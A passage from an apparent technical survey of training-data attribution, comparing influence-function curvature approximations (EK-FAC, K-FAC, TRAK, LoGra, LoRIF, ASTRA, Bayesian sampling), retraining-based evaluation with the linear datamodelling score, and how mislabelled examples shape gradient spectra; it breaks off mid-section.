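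In published comparisons, EK-FAC took far less computation than iterative methods. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) reports that Arnoldi needed about 120 times as much computation as EK-FAC to score each pair of examples for a language model with about 1.6 million parameters. ASTRA, a method from Wang and colleagues, combines the two approaches by using EK-FAC to rescale the steps of an iterative solver. If the solver starts from zero with a step size of 1 and the same damping as EK-FAC, its first step gives the EK-FAC answer. A few hundred more steps reduce the errors from EK-FAC's assumptions.

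### The cost of the training gradients

Even when the inverse takes little compute, the training gradients must still be computed. Grosse and colleagues estimate that going through a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, for every query. They instead scored samples of at least 10 million texts, or the 10,000 texts with the most relevant word overlap, and processed many queries in one pass.

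After each query's gradient matrix is multiplied by the inverse curvature, a rank-32 approximation replaces it so that the queries fit in memory. For the example layer, the approximation takes 262,144 numbers, a sixty-fourth as many as the full matrix. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the approximation hardly changed the influence scores.

Sindlinger and colleagues found a larger effect in a much smaller model. Scores from this method had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.75 with scores from two methods that compress the training gradients instead. But the test covered just 16 pairs of queries per grammatical phenomenon, and it compared differences in influence between two nearly identical sentences. Taking such differences magnifies small errors. The other two methods also introduce errors.

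Memory remains a practical limit. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which describes a software library, reports that full EK-FAC needed 139 GB for OLMo-3-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. A version that first projected both sides of each layer to 64 dimensions needed 40 GB and ran about 27 times faster.

### Shrinking the gradients first

Projection methods compress each gradient to a short vector, store it, and compute the second moment of the short vectors exactly. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix with k rows. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the justification is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which bounds the error from a random projection. For two gradients of length 1, the typical error in their dot product is about 1/√k, or 0.016 for k = 4,096.

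Small errors in the dot products between projected gradients can add up to large errors in the spectrum. Suppose 1,024 gradients have length 1 and are orthogonal, so every eigenvalue of their Gram matrix is 1. After a random projection to 4,096 dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives eigenvalues between 0.25 and 2.25. With more than 4,096 such gradients, some eigenvalues become exactly zero. A projected spectrum is therefore more reliable for large, isolated eigenvalues than for the tail.

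The random matrix can itself be too large. Projecting the example layer to 4,096 dimensions requires a matrix with 69 billion entries. LoGra (Choe et al.) and TrackStar instead apply a small matrix to each side of the gradient. With 64 dimensions per side, the two matrices have about 524,000 entries in total and reduce the gradient to a 64 by 64 table, which also has 4,096 entries. The second-moment matrix of these tables has 16.8 million entries, as many as one K-FAC factor.

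LoGra can also choose the projection from data by keeping the leading eigenvectors of A and B. Keeping the top 64 of each can omit important pairs. If the eigenvalues of both factors fall as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, the first eigenvector of A paired with the 65th of B has eigenvalue 1/65. LoGra would discard this pair but keep the pair of 64th eigenvectors, whose eigenvalue is 1/4,096.

Heo, Rosser and Kim's method, EOGP, avoids this problem by ranking the pairs by their EK-FAC eigenvalues. It then computes a second, exact decomposition from the projected training gradients, which corrects the eigenvectors within the retained space. EOGP stores only the sign of each resulting coordinate, plus one shared scale per layer, so it can keep more coordinates in the same amount of storage.

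Projections with more dimensions preserve more information, but the second-moment matrix grows with the square of the dimension. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) put the practical limit at about 100,000 dimensions per layer. For a GPT-2 small layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, reducing each side by a factor of four leaves 147,456 dimensions and an 87 GB matrix.

LoRIF therefore computes only the r leading eigenvectors. It divides each one's contribution to the influence estimate by λ_k + δ, and the contributions of all other directions by δ. This treats the remaining eigenvalues as zero, which gives a direction too much weight if its true eigenvalue is not small compared with δ. With r = 0, the score is a plain dot product.

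LoRIF also approximates each projected gradient by an outer product of two vectors, so storing a 64 by 64 table takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. With 233,000 stored examples and 1,000 queries, LoGra took 211 seconds, 96% of which went to loading gradients. The outer-product approximation reduced the total to 11 seconds, and using only the leading eigenvectors reduced it to 7. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces unsafe behaviour to training documents, uses the same compression to store 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

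### Which labels each method uses

Methods with the same name can estimate different matrices. Martens and Grosse draw K-FAC's labels from the model, and Grosse and colleagues do the same for EK-FAC. But George and colleagues note that EK-FAC works with either model-drawn or actual labels, and their published algorithm uses actual labels. Dangel and colleagues describe separate versions of K-FAC for the Fisher information and the empirical Fisher. Because A depends only on the inputs, the labels affect only B and the corrected eigenvalues, and both versions share the same input patterns v.

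LoGra, TrackStar and LoRIF use the gradients of the actual training loss, so they estimate M in a projected space. Li and colleagues call this projected matrix a Gauss-Newton approximation, but it can favour well-fitted examples in the same way as M. TrackStar also mixes in the second moment of the query gradients to reduce the weight of directions common to most queries.

TRAK uses the actual labels, but it differentiates the log-odds of the correct label, log(P/(1 − P)), instead of the loss, where P is the label's predicted probability. The loss gradient is −(1 − P) times the gradient of the log-odds, so TRAK's matrix is a projected M with each example's outer product divided by (1 − P)². For a binary classifier, the correction by Wu and colleagues uses the same reweighting.

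The table gives the labels used in each method's main application to influence or curvature, and the largest model among the studies discussed here.

| Method | Labels | Matrix | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanczos | Actual | Hessian | 120 billion parameters (Granziol and Juarev) |
| LiSSA | None needed | Gauss-Newton | 810 million (Grosse and colleagues) |
| K-FAC | From the model | F | GPT-2 medium, about 350 million (Sindlinger and colleagues) |
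| EK-FAC | From the model | F | 52 billion (Grosse and colleagues) |
| TRAK's random projection | Actual | Reweighted M | BERT-base, about 110 million (*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*) |
| TrackStar | Actual | M mixed with query gradients | OLMo-3-7B (*dattri-LLM*) |
| LoGra and LoRIF | Actual | M | Apertus-70B (Li and colleagues) |
| EOGP | Both | F and M | OLMo 2, 32 billion (Heo, Rosser and Kim) |

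These sizes are not directly comparable because the Lanczos run on 120 billion parameters took only ten steps, while LoRIF scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples on Apertus-70B.

EOGP uses the two kinds of labels for separate tasks. It first rescales the gradients by the inverse square root of the damped F, which measures curvature. It then decomposes the second moment of the rescaled training gradients, computed with the actual labels, to choose which directions to store. Heo, Rosser and Kim prove that this choice minimises a worst-case error in the influence scores when future queries are unknown. If M equalled F, the eigenvalues of the rescaled matrix would be λ_k/(λ_k + δ), the same factors that determine how many directions damping leaves active.

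## Does a better curvature matrix predict retraining better?

In small networks, influence scores computed with the exact Hessian or Gauss-Newton matrix usually predict the results of retraining better than scores computed with K-FAC or EK-FAC. But the size of an approximation's error is a poor guide to how much it reduces predictive accuracy. None of the experiments described here changes only the labels used in the curvature matrix, so they do not settle whether the empirical Fisher M predicts retraining worse than the Fisher information F.

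### How to test an influence score

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, where we retrain without example i and compare the change in the query's loss with the estimate. In a neural network, random variation between training runs can hide this change, because the query's loss also depends on the starting weights and the order of the batches. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.05 and removing the example raises the loss by 0.001. If we average R runs with the example and R runs without it, the difference has a standard error of 0.05√(2/R). We need 5,000 runs on each side to reduce the standard error to the size of the effect.

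Removing many examples at once has a larger effect. Most recent studies therefore use the linear datamodelling score (LDS), which comes from *TRAK*:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each typically containing half of the examples.
2. Train several models on each subset with different random seeds, and average the query's loss over them.
3. Predict the result for each subset by adding up the influence scores of the examples in it.
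4. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the averages across subsets, then average it over many queries.

A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order is no better than chance.

Variation between random seeds limits the LDS that even a perfect method can reach. If the variance between seeds is ten times the variance between subsets, a perfect prediction has a correlation of only √(1/11), or 0.30, with the results of single runs. Averaging 50 runs per subset raises the limit to √(1/1.2), or 0.91. These figures are for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly. Scores from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore hard to compare.

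The LDS also does not depend on the scale of the scores, so M and F would get the same LDS with undamped scores if one were a constant multiple of the other. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work that estimated the effects of removing groups of examples. Those estimates had high rank correlations with the true effects but sometimes large absolute errors.

Removing half of the data is a much larger change than the small change in weight that the influence formula assumes. The test makes sense only if the effects of individual examples roughly add up, and Wang and colleagues cite evidence that these effects do. They also note that a single badly wrong score can lower the LDS, because it enters the sum for every subset that contains the example. Another test removes only the highest-ranked examples and checks whether the prediction changes, so it depends only on the top of the ranking.

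### From the Hessian to K-FAC in small networks

Hong and colleagues used networks small enough that they could compute every matrix exactly. They trained fully connected classifiers on a data set of 1,797 handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, with 1,617 images for training. The largest one-layer network, with 128 hidden units, has about 9,600 parameters. They chose the smooth tanh activation so that the Hessian would differ from the Gauss-Newton matrix within layers as well as between them. For each setting, they trained 5,000 models, 50 on each of 100 random halves of the training set.

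The study replaced the Hessian in four steps. The first step uses the Gauss-Newton matrix. The second keeps only the blocks for individual layers, so it ignores relations between layers. The third replaces each block with its EK-FAC approximation, and the fourth replaces EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues with K-FAC's, which are products of the Kronecker factors' eigenvalues.

To measure the error of an approximation Ĥ, they multiplied each training gradient by the inverse of Ĥ and then by the true Hessian H, and checked how closely the result matched the original gradient:

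error = (1/n) Σ_i ‖HĤ⁻¹g_i − g_i‖² / ‖g_i‖²

Hong and colleagues report that, across the settings, methods with a lower error had a higher LDS. The Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix did best, followed by the layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The table shows each step's share of the total change over the four steps from the Hessian to K-FAC. In each cell, the first number is the step's percentage of the added error, and the second is its percentage of the lost LDS.

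| Hidden layers × units, epochs | Gauss-Newton | Layer blocks | EK-FAC | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 16, 10 | 4 / 72 | 7 / 13 | 30 / −2 | 60 / 18 |
| 8 × 16, 100 | 3 / 19 | 13 / 26 | 27 / 30 | 58 / 24 |
| 8 × 16, 1,000 | 0 / 5 | 8 / 47 | 51 / 9 | 41 / 39 |
| 1 × 16, 100 | 0 / 12 | 7 / 9 | 29 / 34 | 65 / 46 |
| 4 × 16, 100 | 0 / 40 | 9 / 25 | 39 / 12 | 52 / 24 |
| 1 × 32, 100 | 1 / 12 | 20 / 47 | 9 / 10 | 70 / 31 |
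| 1 × 64, 100 | 4 / 19 | 22 / 25 | 39 / 21 | 35 / 35 |
| 1 × 128, 100 | 9 / 14 | 20 / 43 | 26 / 10 | 45 / 32 |

The paper's abstract attributes most of the error and most of the lost accuracy to K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues. The table supports the first claim but not the second. Averaged over the eight settings, the wrong eigenvalues account for 53% of the error but only 31% of the lost LDS. They are the largest source of error in six settings and the largest source of lost LDS in two. Ignoring the relation between layers accounts for almost as much of the lost LDS, 29% on average, although it adds much less error.

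The mismatch between error and lost LDS is clearest in the network with four hidden layers, where switching to the Gauss-Newton matrix accounts for 0.17% of the error but 40% of the lost LDS.

The error formula suggests a reason. Suppose H and Ĥ share an eigenvector, with eigenvalues h and ĥ. A gradient along that eigenvector has an error of (h/ĥ − 1)², which is 81 if ĥ is ten times too small but 0.81 if it is ten times too large. A few underestimated eigenvalues can therefore account for most of the total error. If Ĥ is H/2, the error is 1, although the ranking of the examples is the same as with H.

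Other measurements help explain when each step matters. The difference between the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix shrank during training, which fits the first step's large loss after 10 epochs and small loss after 1,000. Curvature shared between layers increased strongly with depth, and the eigenvectors that K-FAC and EK-FAC use matched the true ones less well in deeper networks.

The percentages should be read with some caution because they are shares of different totals. After 1,000 epochs the methods' scores were close together, so 47% of the loss there may be small. Hong and colleagues also warn of considerable uncertainty for short training and deep networks, and the 72% figure comes from a deep network trained briefly.

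Instead of damping, they discarded every eigenvalue with an absolute value below 0.0001, and they did not vary this cut-off. Because each matrix has different eigenvalues, each step could change which directions remained as well as their weights. Damping would reduce the effect of errors in small eigenvalues, so the order of importance could be different in methods that use it.

### More accurate inverses in larger networks

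Wang and colleagues' method, ASTRA, allows a similar test on larger models. It starts with EK-FAC's answer and iteratively improves it towards the one given by the inverse of the full damped Gauss-Newton matrix, which includes the interactions between layers. Their paper compares ASTRA with EK-FAC at the same damping, so the two differ mainly in how accurately they approximate the inverse.

The comparison covered MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), two regression problems, CIFAR-10 with the convolutional network ResNet-9, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Each setting used between 1,000 and 10,000 models, each trained on a random half of the data.

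ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting, and its LDS was often around 0.5. Averaging scores over several models trained with different seeds often raised ASTRA's LDS to 0.6. The gap between the methods was largest for ResNet-9, where the LDS after averaging was 0.6 with ASTRA and 0.25 with EK-FAC. EK-FAC makes further assumptions for convolutional layers, such as that derivatives at different positions in an image are uncorrelated, and ASTRA's later steps correct the resulting errors.

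Averaging over models helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues suggest that what limits accuracy depends on the setting. Averaging reduces the error from using a single trained model, but it can't remove an error that the curvature approximation repeats in every model.

They set the damping, δ, from the length of training instead of tuning it. They divided each training run into three segments, set δ for each to 1/(ηK), where η is the learning rate and K is the number of steps in the segment, and then averaged over the segments. For MNIST, momentum raises the effective learning rate from 0.03 to 0.3, and each segment has 640 steps, so δ is 1/(0.3 × 640), or about 0.0052. This applies the earlier comparison between damping and stopping after a limited number of steps.

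In a separate experiment on MNIST and FashionMNIST, with δ reduced to 0.0001, Wang and colleagues tested how much small eigenvalues contribute. They projected the preconditioned query gradient onto the EK-FAC eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceeded a threshold, which they lowered tenfold at a time from 0.1 to 0.00001. Keeping only the high-curvature directions lowered the LDS substantially. The LDS also kept rising after the iterative solver had converged in those directions.

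This is direct evidence that directions with small eigenvalues help to predict retraining, at least in these two networks. Methods that keep only the leading eigenvectors may therefore predict it less accurately. But the eigenvectors came from EK-FAC, which may mix directions of high and low curvature, so the experiment cannot show how much any particular part of the true spectrum contributes.

### The Fisher information and the empirical Fisher

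*Under the Influence*, by Sindlinger and colleagues, compares K-FAC, which estimates F, with TrackStar, which uses a compressed version of M, and with the plain dot product of compressed gradients. They scaled the gradients to unit length in all three methods.

Their test instead uses retraining to choose the queries. They trained GPT-2-style language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained again without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the queries that the first model answered correctly and the second did not, which suggests that the removed sentences had taught the model the answer. Then they checked how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the pattern or fact. A sentence ranks highly if it has more influence on the correct version of the query than on the incorrect one.

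K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns. TrackStar did best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. The plain dot product was consistently the weakest. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the pattern. The highest figure was 35% for facts and 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", which keyword search found perfectly.

The factual results are harder to interpret. Removing the sentences about the tested facts lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points, so the models had often learned these facts from other text or could guess them. Only 52 facts in one corpus and 261 in the other met the condition for inclusion.

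K-FAC and TrackStar differ in more than their choice of labels. K-FAC also relies on its independence assumption, and TrackStar mixes in query gradients, so any of these differences could account for the results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a fine-tuning study in which K-FAC and EK-FAC agreed better with leave-one-out retraining than TrackStar did, but that study also compared whole methods rather than the choice of labels alone.

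They also compared K-FAC with EK-FAC, and the results differ sharply from those of Hong and colleagues. When the rest of the procedure was the same, the two methods' scores had rank correlations of at least 0.97. With the better of two damping values, an average of 56.1% of EK-FAC's top ten sentences contained the pattern, compared with 55.9% for K-FAC. Damping may explain part of the disagreement, because it reduces the effect of errors in the small eigenvalues. The tests also measure different things, since a method can put the right sentences in the top ten and still assign inaccurate scores to the rest of the data.

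TRAK provides further indirect evidence. Its matrix is a compressed M in which the examples have different weights. Wang and colleagues found that ASTRA predicted retraining better than TRAK in most settings. But TRAK's results also depend on the size of its random projection. For the 3,072 CIFAR-10 training images, they tried sizes from 128 to 20,480 and found that 512 worked best. We would expect this if linearly independent gradients make undamped scores uninformative, because 3,072 gradients cannot all be linearly independent in 512 dimensions.

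A direct test would be to fit K-FAC twice to the same examples, once with labels drawn from the model and once with the actual labels. The damping would have to scale with each matrix's eigenvalues, because M is much smaller than F in a well-fitted network. Comparing both sets of scores with the same retrained models would isolate the effect of the labels. Repeating the test at several stages of training would show whether M's bias towards well-fitted examples matters in practice.

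### Whether the scores approximate retraining at all

An exact inverse helps only as far as the influence formula itself predicts retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi questioned whether it does in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). According to Hong and colleagues, Basu and colleagues found that estimates could disagree with leave-one-out retraining, and that the agreement depended on the network's depth, the regularisation and the choice of query. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to the design of the test and argued that regularisation alone does not solve the problem.

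Wang and colleagues add that a poor inverse can make influence functions look less reliable than they are. Their results support this for ResNet-9, where a better inverse more than doubled the LDS of the averaged scores. But an LDS of 0.6 leaves much of the variation in the ranks unexplained, and with 50 runs per subset, noise from random seeds probably doesn't account for all of it.

Bae and colleagues gave a different explanation in 2022. They argued that the damped Gauss-Newton formula approximates the proximal Bregman response, the target that Grosse and colleagues used when they compared the formula with the plain dot product. For squared error, this response is the change in the model's behaviour when the parameters move from their trained values θˢ to the minimum of

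(1/n) Σ_j ½‖f_j(θ) − f_j(θˢ)‖² + (δ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² − (1/n) ℓ_i(θ)

where f_j is the model's output on example j. The first two terms keep the predictions and parameters close to their trained values, and the third raises the loss on example i. For other losses, a Bregman divergence replaces the squared difference in the first term. It is the loss at the new output minus the value that a straight-line approximation at the old output would give.

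The first two terms have zero gradient at θˢ even if training has not converged. Their second derivative there is G + δI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, because the term with the curvature of the outputs is multiplied by a difference of zero. If we replace ℓ_i by its linear approximation and the other terms by their quadratic approximations, the minimum moves by

(1/n)(G + δI)⁻¹g_i

which is the damped influence estimate. So the formula does not need a unique minimum or a fully trained model when this response is the target.

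The response can be far from the effect of retraining. In the earlier two-parameter model, the Gauss-Newton formula estimated that removing one example would lower its prediction by 0.01, but retraining without that example lowered it by 1.99. The first term of the modified objective still includes the removed example, so it penalizes any change to that prediction, whereas retraining from scratch has no such penalty.

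The gap also arises partly because retraining starts from scratch and the original training may not have converged. Wang and colleagues note that averaging over models can reduce the effect of starting from scratch. To address incomplete convergence, they tested SOURCE, which follows an example's effect through successive segments of training. Improving SOURCE's inverses with ASTRA also raised the LDS in most settings.

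Schioppa and colleagues examined the same gap in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on What Influence Functions Do* (2023). They concluded that most of the formula's assumptions can be handled, but that parameters trained with and without an example diverge as training continues. The predictions therefore become less accurate over time, even when training involves no randomness. The scores were still useful over short periods, since a few fine-tuning steps on influential examples could correct a model's mistakes.

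If Bae and colleagues are right, a better inverse will bring the estimate closer to the linearised response, but may not bring it closer to the result of retraining. The higher LDS in the experiments above is therefore an empirical finding, not a guaranteed consequence of the derivation.

### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* introduced the sampling method that Lee and colleagues used to avoid inverting the Hessian. The probability of sampling a parameter setting θ is proportional to

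exp(−N L(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²)

where θ* is the trained setting, L is the average training loss, N is an effective number of examples and γ controls how close the samples stay to θ*. Giving example i an extra weight ε multiplies each probability by exp(−εℓ_i), so settings with a high loss on that example become less common. Differentiating the query's average loss with respect to ε gives minus the covariance between the two losses. If they rise and fall together across the samples, the method predicts that removing the example would raise the query's loss.

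If the training loss is quadratic near θ* and the two individual losses are linear, this covariance is

(1/N) g_qᵀ(H + (γ/N)I)⁻¹g_i

which is the usual influence estimate with damping γ/N. Sampling doesn't require these approximations, so it can include effects that a single Hessian misses.

The main retraining test, on CIFAR-10, used N = 200 and γ = 10,000. This corresponds to a damping of 50, compared with at most 0.1 in the main ASTRA experiments. If the loss were quadratic, the score would be close to a plain dot product unless the Hessian had eigenvalues of about 50 or more. But the network has 1,972,792 parameters, and if the loss is nearly flat in most directions, γ alone allows a typical distance from θ* of √(1,972,792/10,000), or about 14. The quadratic approximation may not hold that far from θ*, so the score need not resemble a dot product.

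In that test, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC had similar LDS values, and both did better than TRAK and the plain dot product. The Bayesian method scored slightly higher than EK-FAC when the set of training examples was small and slightly lower when it was large. EK-FAC was about five times faster on this small network.

The LDS varied considerably across five repetitions of the whole experiment with different seeds, but the methods were consistent with one another within each repetition. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* suggests that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions do not capture the true effects of individual examples. Another possible explanation is that the model used to compute the scores had trained for eight epochs and the retrained models for only one, so the scores were predicting the behaviour of models at a different stage of training.

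The published formula for this test also ranks queries within each subset, whereas Hong and colleagues rank subsets for each query. If the code follows the formula, the two sets of LDS values measure different things.

The Bayesian method did worse on Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on random halves of a set of 4,096 text sequences.

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
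|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| Bayesian influence | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The Bayesian figure was the best from a wide search over settings. EK-FAC also did only slightly better than the dot product, so curvature added little in this test.

Lee and colleagues also checked the timing of the Bayesian estimates by retraining. In their small network for animals and plants, they removed an example for a short period instead of the whole run. The losses on other examples changed most when they removed the example at the peak of its estimated influence. A curvature matrix computed only at the end of training doesn't capture that timing.

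## Which training examples produce which part of the spectrum?

Every eigenvalue of M is an average over the training examples, so we can calculate each example's contribution. In image classifiers trained with many wrong labels, the mislabelled examples contribute most to spreading the gradients' variance over many directions. Individual directions are harder to interpret, because eigenvectors can mix several patterns, and in language models the similarity between gradients seems to depend more on the form of an answer than on its subject.

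### Shares and participation ratios

Example i's share of the k-th eigenvalue, which appeared earlier as a squared entry of a Gram eigenvector, can also be written as

s_ik = (u_k·g_i)² / (nλ_k)

Bernstein and colleagues summarise how widely the contributions are spread with the participation ratio, which in terms of the shares is

1 / (n Σ_i s_ik²)

An eigenvalue's participation ratio is 1 if all n examples contribute equally to it and 1/n if only one contributes. In the three-gradient example, where M = diag(6, 1/3), two examples contribute equally to the large eigenvalue, so its participation ratio is 1/(3 × ½) = 2/3. Only one example contributes to the small eigenvalue, so its ratio is 1/3.

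Intermediate values of the ratio are easy to misread. If the projections on a direction follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the ratio is about 1/3 in a large data set, even though almost every example contributes. The ratio is this low because squaring gives the largest projections disproportionate weight.

The participation ratio can also be arbitrary when eigenvalues are equal. For the two gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), both eigenvalues are ½, and any two perpendicular directions are eigenvectors. Each direction's participation ratio is ½ if we choose the axes and 1 if we choose the diagonals. Each example's total contribution over both directions is the same either way, so when eigenvalues are close together, adding up contributions over the group of eigenvectors is safer.

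### What raises the effective rank

The effective rank describes the whole spectrum instead of one eigenvalue. Let p_k be the k-th eigenvalue divided by the sum of all of them. The effective rank is

R = exp(H), where H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

R is 1 if a single direction carries all the variance and r if r directions carry equal shares of it. In the three-gradient example, the values of p_k are 18/19 and 1/19, so R ≈ 1.23. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) credits this definition to Roy and Vetterli and compares R with 1/Σ_k p_k², which is never larger than R and is about 1.11 in the example. This second quantity is also called the "participation ratio", but it counts directions rather than examples.

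Bathula and Joshi differentiate R to find which directions increase it. If T is the sum of the eigenvalues, then raising λ_k slightly changes R at the rate

β_k = (R/T)(ln(1/p_k) − H)

This is positive when p_k is below 1/R. For example, if the effective rank is 50, adding variance in a direction raises the effective rank when that direction carries less than 2% of the total variance, and lowers it when the direction carries more.

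The effect is strongest in directions that carry no variance, because ln(1/p_k) grows without limit as p_k approaches zero. If one direction carries all the variance and we move 1% of it to an unused direction, the effective rank rises from 1 to about 1.06.

### Removing one example

To find out which examples keep the effective rank high, Bathula and Joshi remove them one at a time. They use the gradient covariance C, so removing an example also changes the mean. Write d_i = g_i − ḡ for the example's deviation from the mean. Converted from sums to averages, their formula for the covariance of the remaining examples is

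C₋ᵢ = (n/(n − 1)) [C − d_i d_iᵀ/(n − 1)]

The factor in front has no effect on the effective rank, because R depends only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. An example's rank contribution is R for the full set minus R without the example. For a small deviation, it is approximately

(1/(n − 1)) Σ_k β_k (u_k·d_i)²

An example therefore contributes positively if its deviation lies mainly in weak directions and negatively if it lies mainly in strong ones. The same holds without centring. In the three-gradient example, removing the lone gradient (0, 1) lowers the effective rank of M from 1.23 to 1, while removing one of the two shared gradients raises it to 1.38.

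The approximate contributions sum to exactly zero over all the examples, because Σ_k β_k λ_k = 0. If one group has a positive average, the rest must have a negative one. A negative average for correctly labelled examples therefore adds little information beyond the positive average for mislabelled ones.

### The rise and fall under label noise

Bathula and Joshi trained image classifiers on 20,000 CIFAR images after replacing a fraction of the labels with random wrong ones. Every five epochs, they computed the effective rank of the last layer's gradient covariance, using 4,096 of the images for CIFAR-10 and 2,048 for CIFAR-100.

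With half the labels wrong, the effective rank rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels and then fell while training continued. For the convolutional network ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the peak came on average at epoch 52 of 100. More wrong labels produced a higher peak:

| Wrong labels | Peak effective rank |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28.9 |
| 20% | 62.7 |
| 30% | 70.4 |
| 40% | 79.0 |
| 50% | 87.9 |
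| 60% | 97.1 |

These are averages over three training runs. The gradients of the mislabelled examples, taken separately, had about twice the effective rank of those of the correctly labelled examples. Centring made almost no difference. In five runs with 50% wrong labels, the peak was 86.0 for C and 85.3 for the last layer's block of M.

The theory explains why mislabelled gradients can raise the effective rank R at a given checkpoint, but not why R falls later. Multiplying every gradient by the same number leaves R unchanged, so shrinking gradients alone can't explain the fall. The variance must become concentrated in fewer directions, which would happen if most examples became well fitted and the large gradients of the remaining few dominated the covariance.

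Bathula and Joshi interpret the rise as a sign of memorisation, but wrong labels can add gradient directions even when none is specific to one image. Suppose the network's features and predictions depended only on an image's true class. With correct labels, the last-layer gradients of ten classes would span at most 10 dimensions. With random wrong labels, they could span up to 90, because each class can receive nine wrong labels. The measured peaks of 28.9 and 97.1 exceed these limits, so the combinations of true and wrong labels could account for much of the increase, but not all of it.

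An experiment with human labelling errors fits this explanation. It used a split of CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by people, and about 40% of the labels in that split were wrong. The effective rank peaked at 59.4, compared with 79.0 for 40% random errors. People probably confuse similar classes more often than dissimilar ones, which would concentrate their errors in fewer combinations of classes.

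Participation ratios could help distinguish between the two explanations. With half the labels wrong, each combination would have about 23 of the 4,096 examples. A direction that those examples share equally would have a participation ratio of about 0.006, while a direction specific to one image would have one of about 0.0002.

### Who contributes most

At the peak, Bathula and Joshi computed the exact rank contributions of 2,048 examples and counted how many of the top 100 were mislabelled. The table gives averages over five runs. The last column is the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example has a higher contribution than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance.

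| Data | Network | Wrong labels overall | Wrong labels in top 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | About 50% | 96.2% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | About 50% | 95.0% | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | About 50% | 69.2% | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | About 50% | 92.2% | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10N | ResNet18 | 39.7% | 94.4% | 0.61 |

The highest-ranked examples are almost all mislabelled in the convolutional networks, but the ranking as a whole separates the groups only moderately well. Loss is better at detecting mislabelled examples. In one run of the small convolutional network, ranking by loss gave a probability of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the rank contribution. Bathula and Joshi accept this and present the contribution as a description of the spectrum, not as a way to find bad labels.

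Since a high loss usually means a large gradient, the result might only reflect how badly the network fits an example. An experiment on ResNet18 tested this by comparing three groups: correctly labelled examples with a low loss, correctly labelled examples with the highest losses, and mislabelled examples whose wrong labels the network had already learned. The mislabelled examples made up 96% of the top 100 contributors. The correctly labelled, high-loss examples made up less than 1%, and their average contribution was slightly negative.

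The control shows that a high loss alone does not produce a high contribution. However, the learned wrong labels had an average contribution of 0.075, about six times the 0.0125 for all mislabelled examples in one run of the main experiment. This is puzzling because an example with a small loss should have a short gradient, so removing it should change little. A smaller sample in the control could explain the difference, since each removal would then have a larger effect. Loss is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, as Bathula and Joshi point out.

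The approximate formula for the contributions worked well for the two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where its values had rank correlations of at least 0.96 with the exact ones. The correlation was 0.70 for the vision transformer and 0.65 for CIFAR-100. For the transformer, the formula gave mislabelled examples a slightly lower average contribution than correctly labelled ones, although the exact average was higher for mislabelled examples.

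The share of the mislabelled gradients' variance that lay outside the span of the correctly labelled gradients also varied widely. It was zero in the small convolutional network, 8% in ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, 15% in the transformer and 59% on CIFAR-100. The size of the last layer may explain part of this pattern. The small network's gradients can span at most 1,161 dimensions, while those on CIFAR-100 can span more than 50,000, so the correctly labelled examples leave far more directions unused on CIFAR-100.

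All of these results concern the last layer, which holds a small part of a network's parameters, and they may not carry over to the full matrix. The experiments also required knowing in advance which labels were wrong. The peak can be identified only after training ends, and so can the start of the rise, which Bathula and Joshi define as the point where the increase reaches 20% of its eventual maximum. In the runs with random wrong labels, the rise started on average 28 to 43 epochs before test accuracy had dropped by three percentage points. For the transformer, the average start ranged from 22 epochs before the drop to 7 epochs after it, depending on the thresholds.

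### Why an eigenvector need not be a behaviour

An eigenvector may not correspond to something the model has learned, such as arithmetic or a habit of refusing requests, partly because eigenvectors must be orthogonal and the gradients for two behaviours need not be.

Suppose half the examples teach one behaviour and have the gradient (1, 0), and half teach another and have the gradient (0.71, 0.71), at 45° to the first. The eigenvalues of M are about 0.85 and 0.15. The first eigenvector lies halfway between the two gradients, at 22.5° to each, so it blends the two behaviours. The second is perpendicular to the first and contrasts the behaviours. Every example contributes equally to both eigenvalues, so both participation ratios are 1, and we can't tell from them that there are two groups.

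A second obstacle is instability. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, bound the angle φ by which an eigenvector can turn when a matrix changes:

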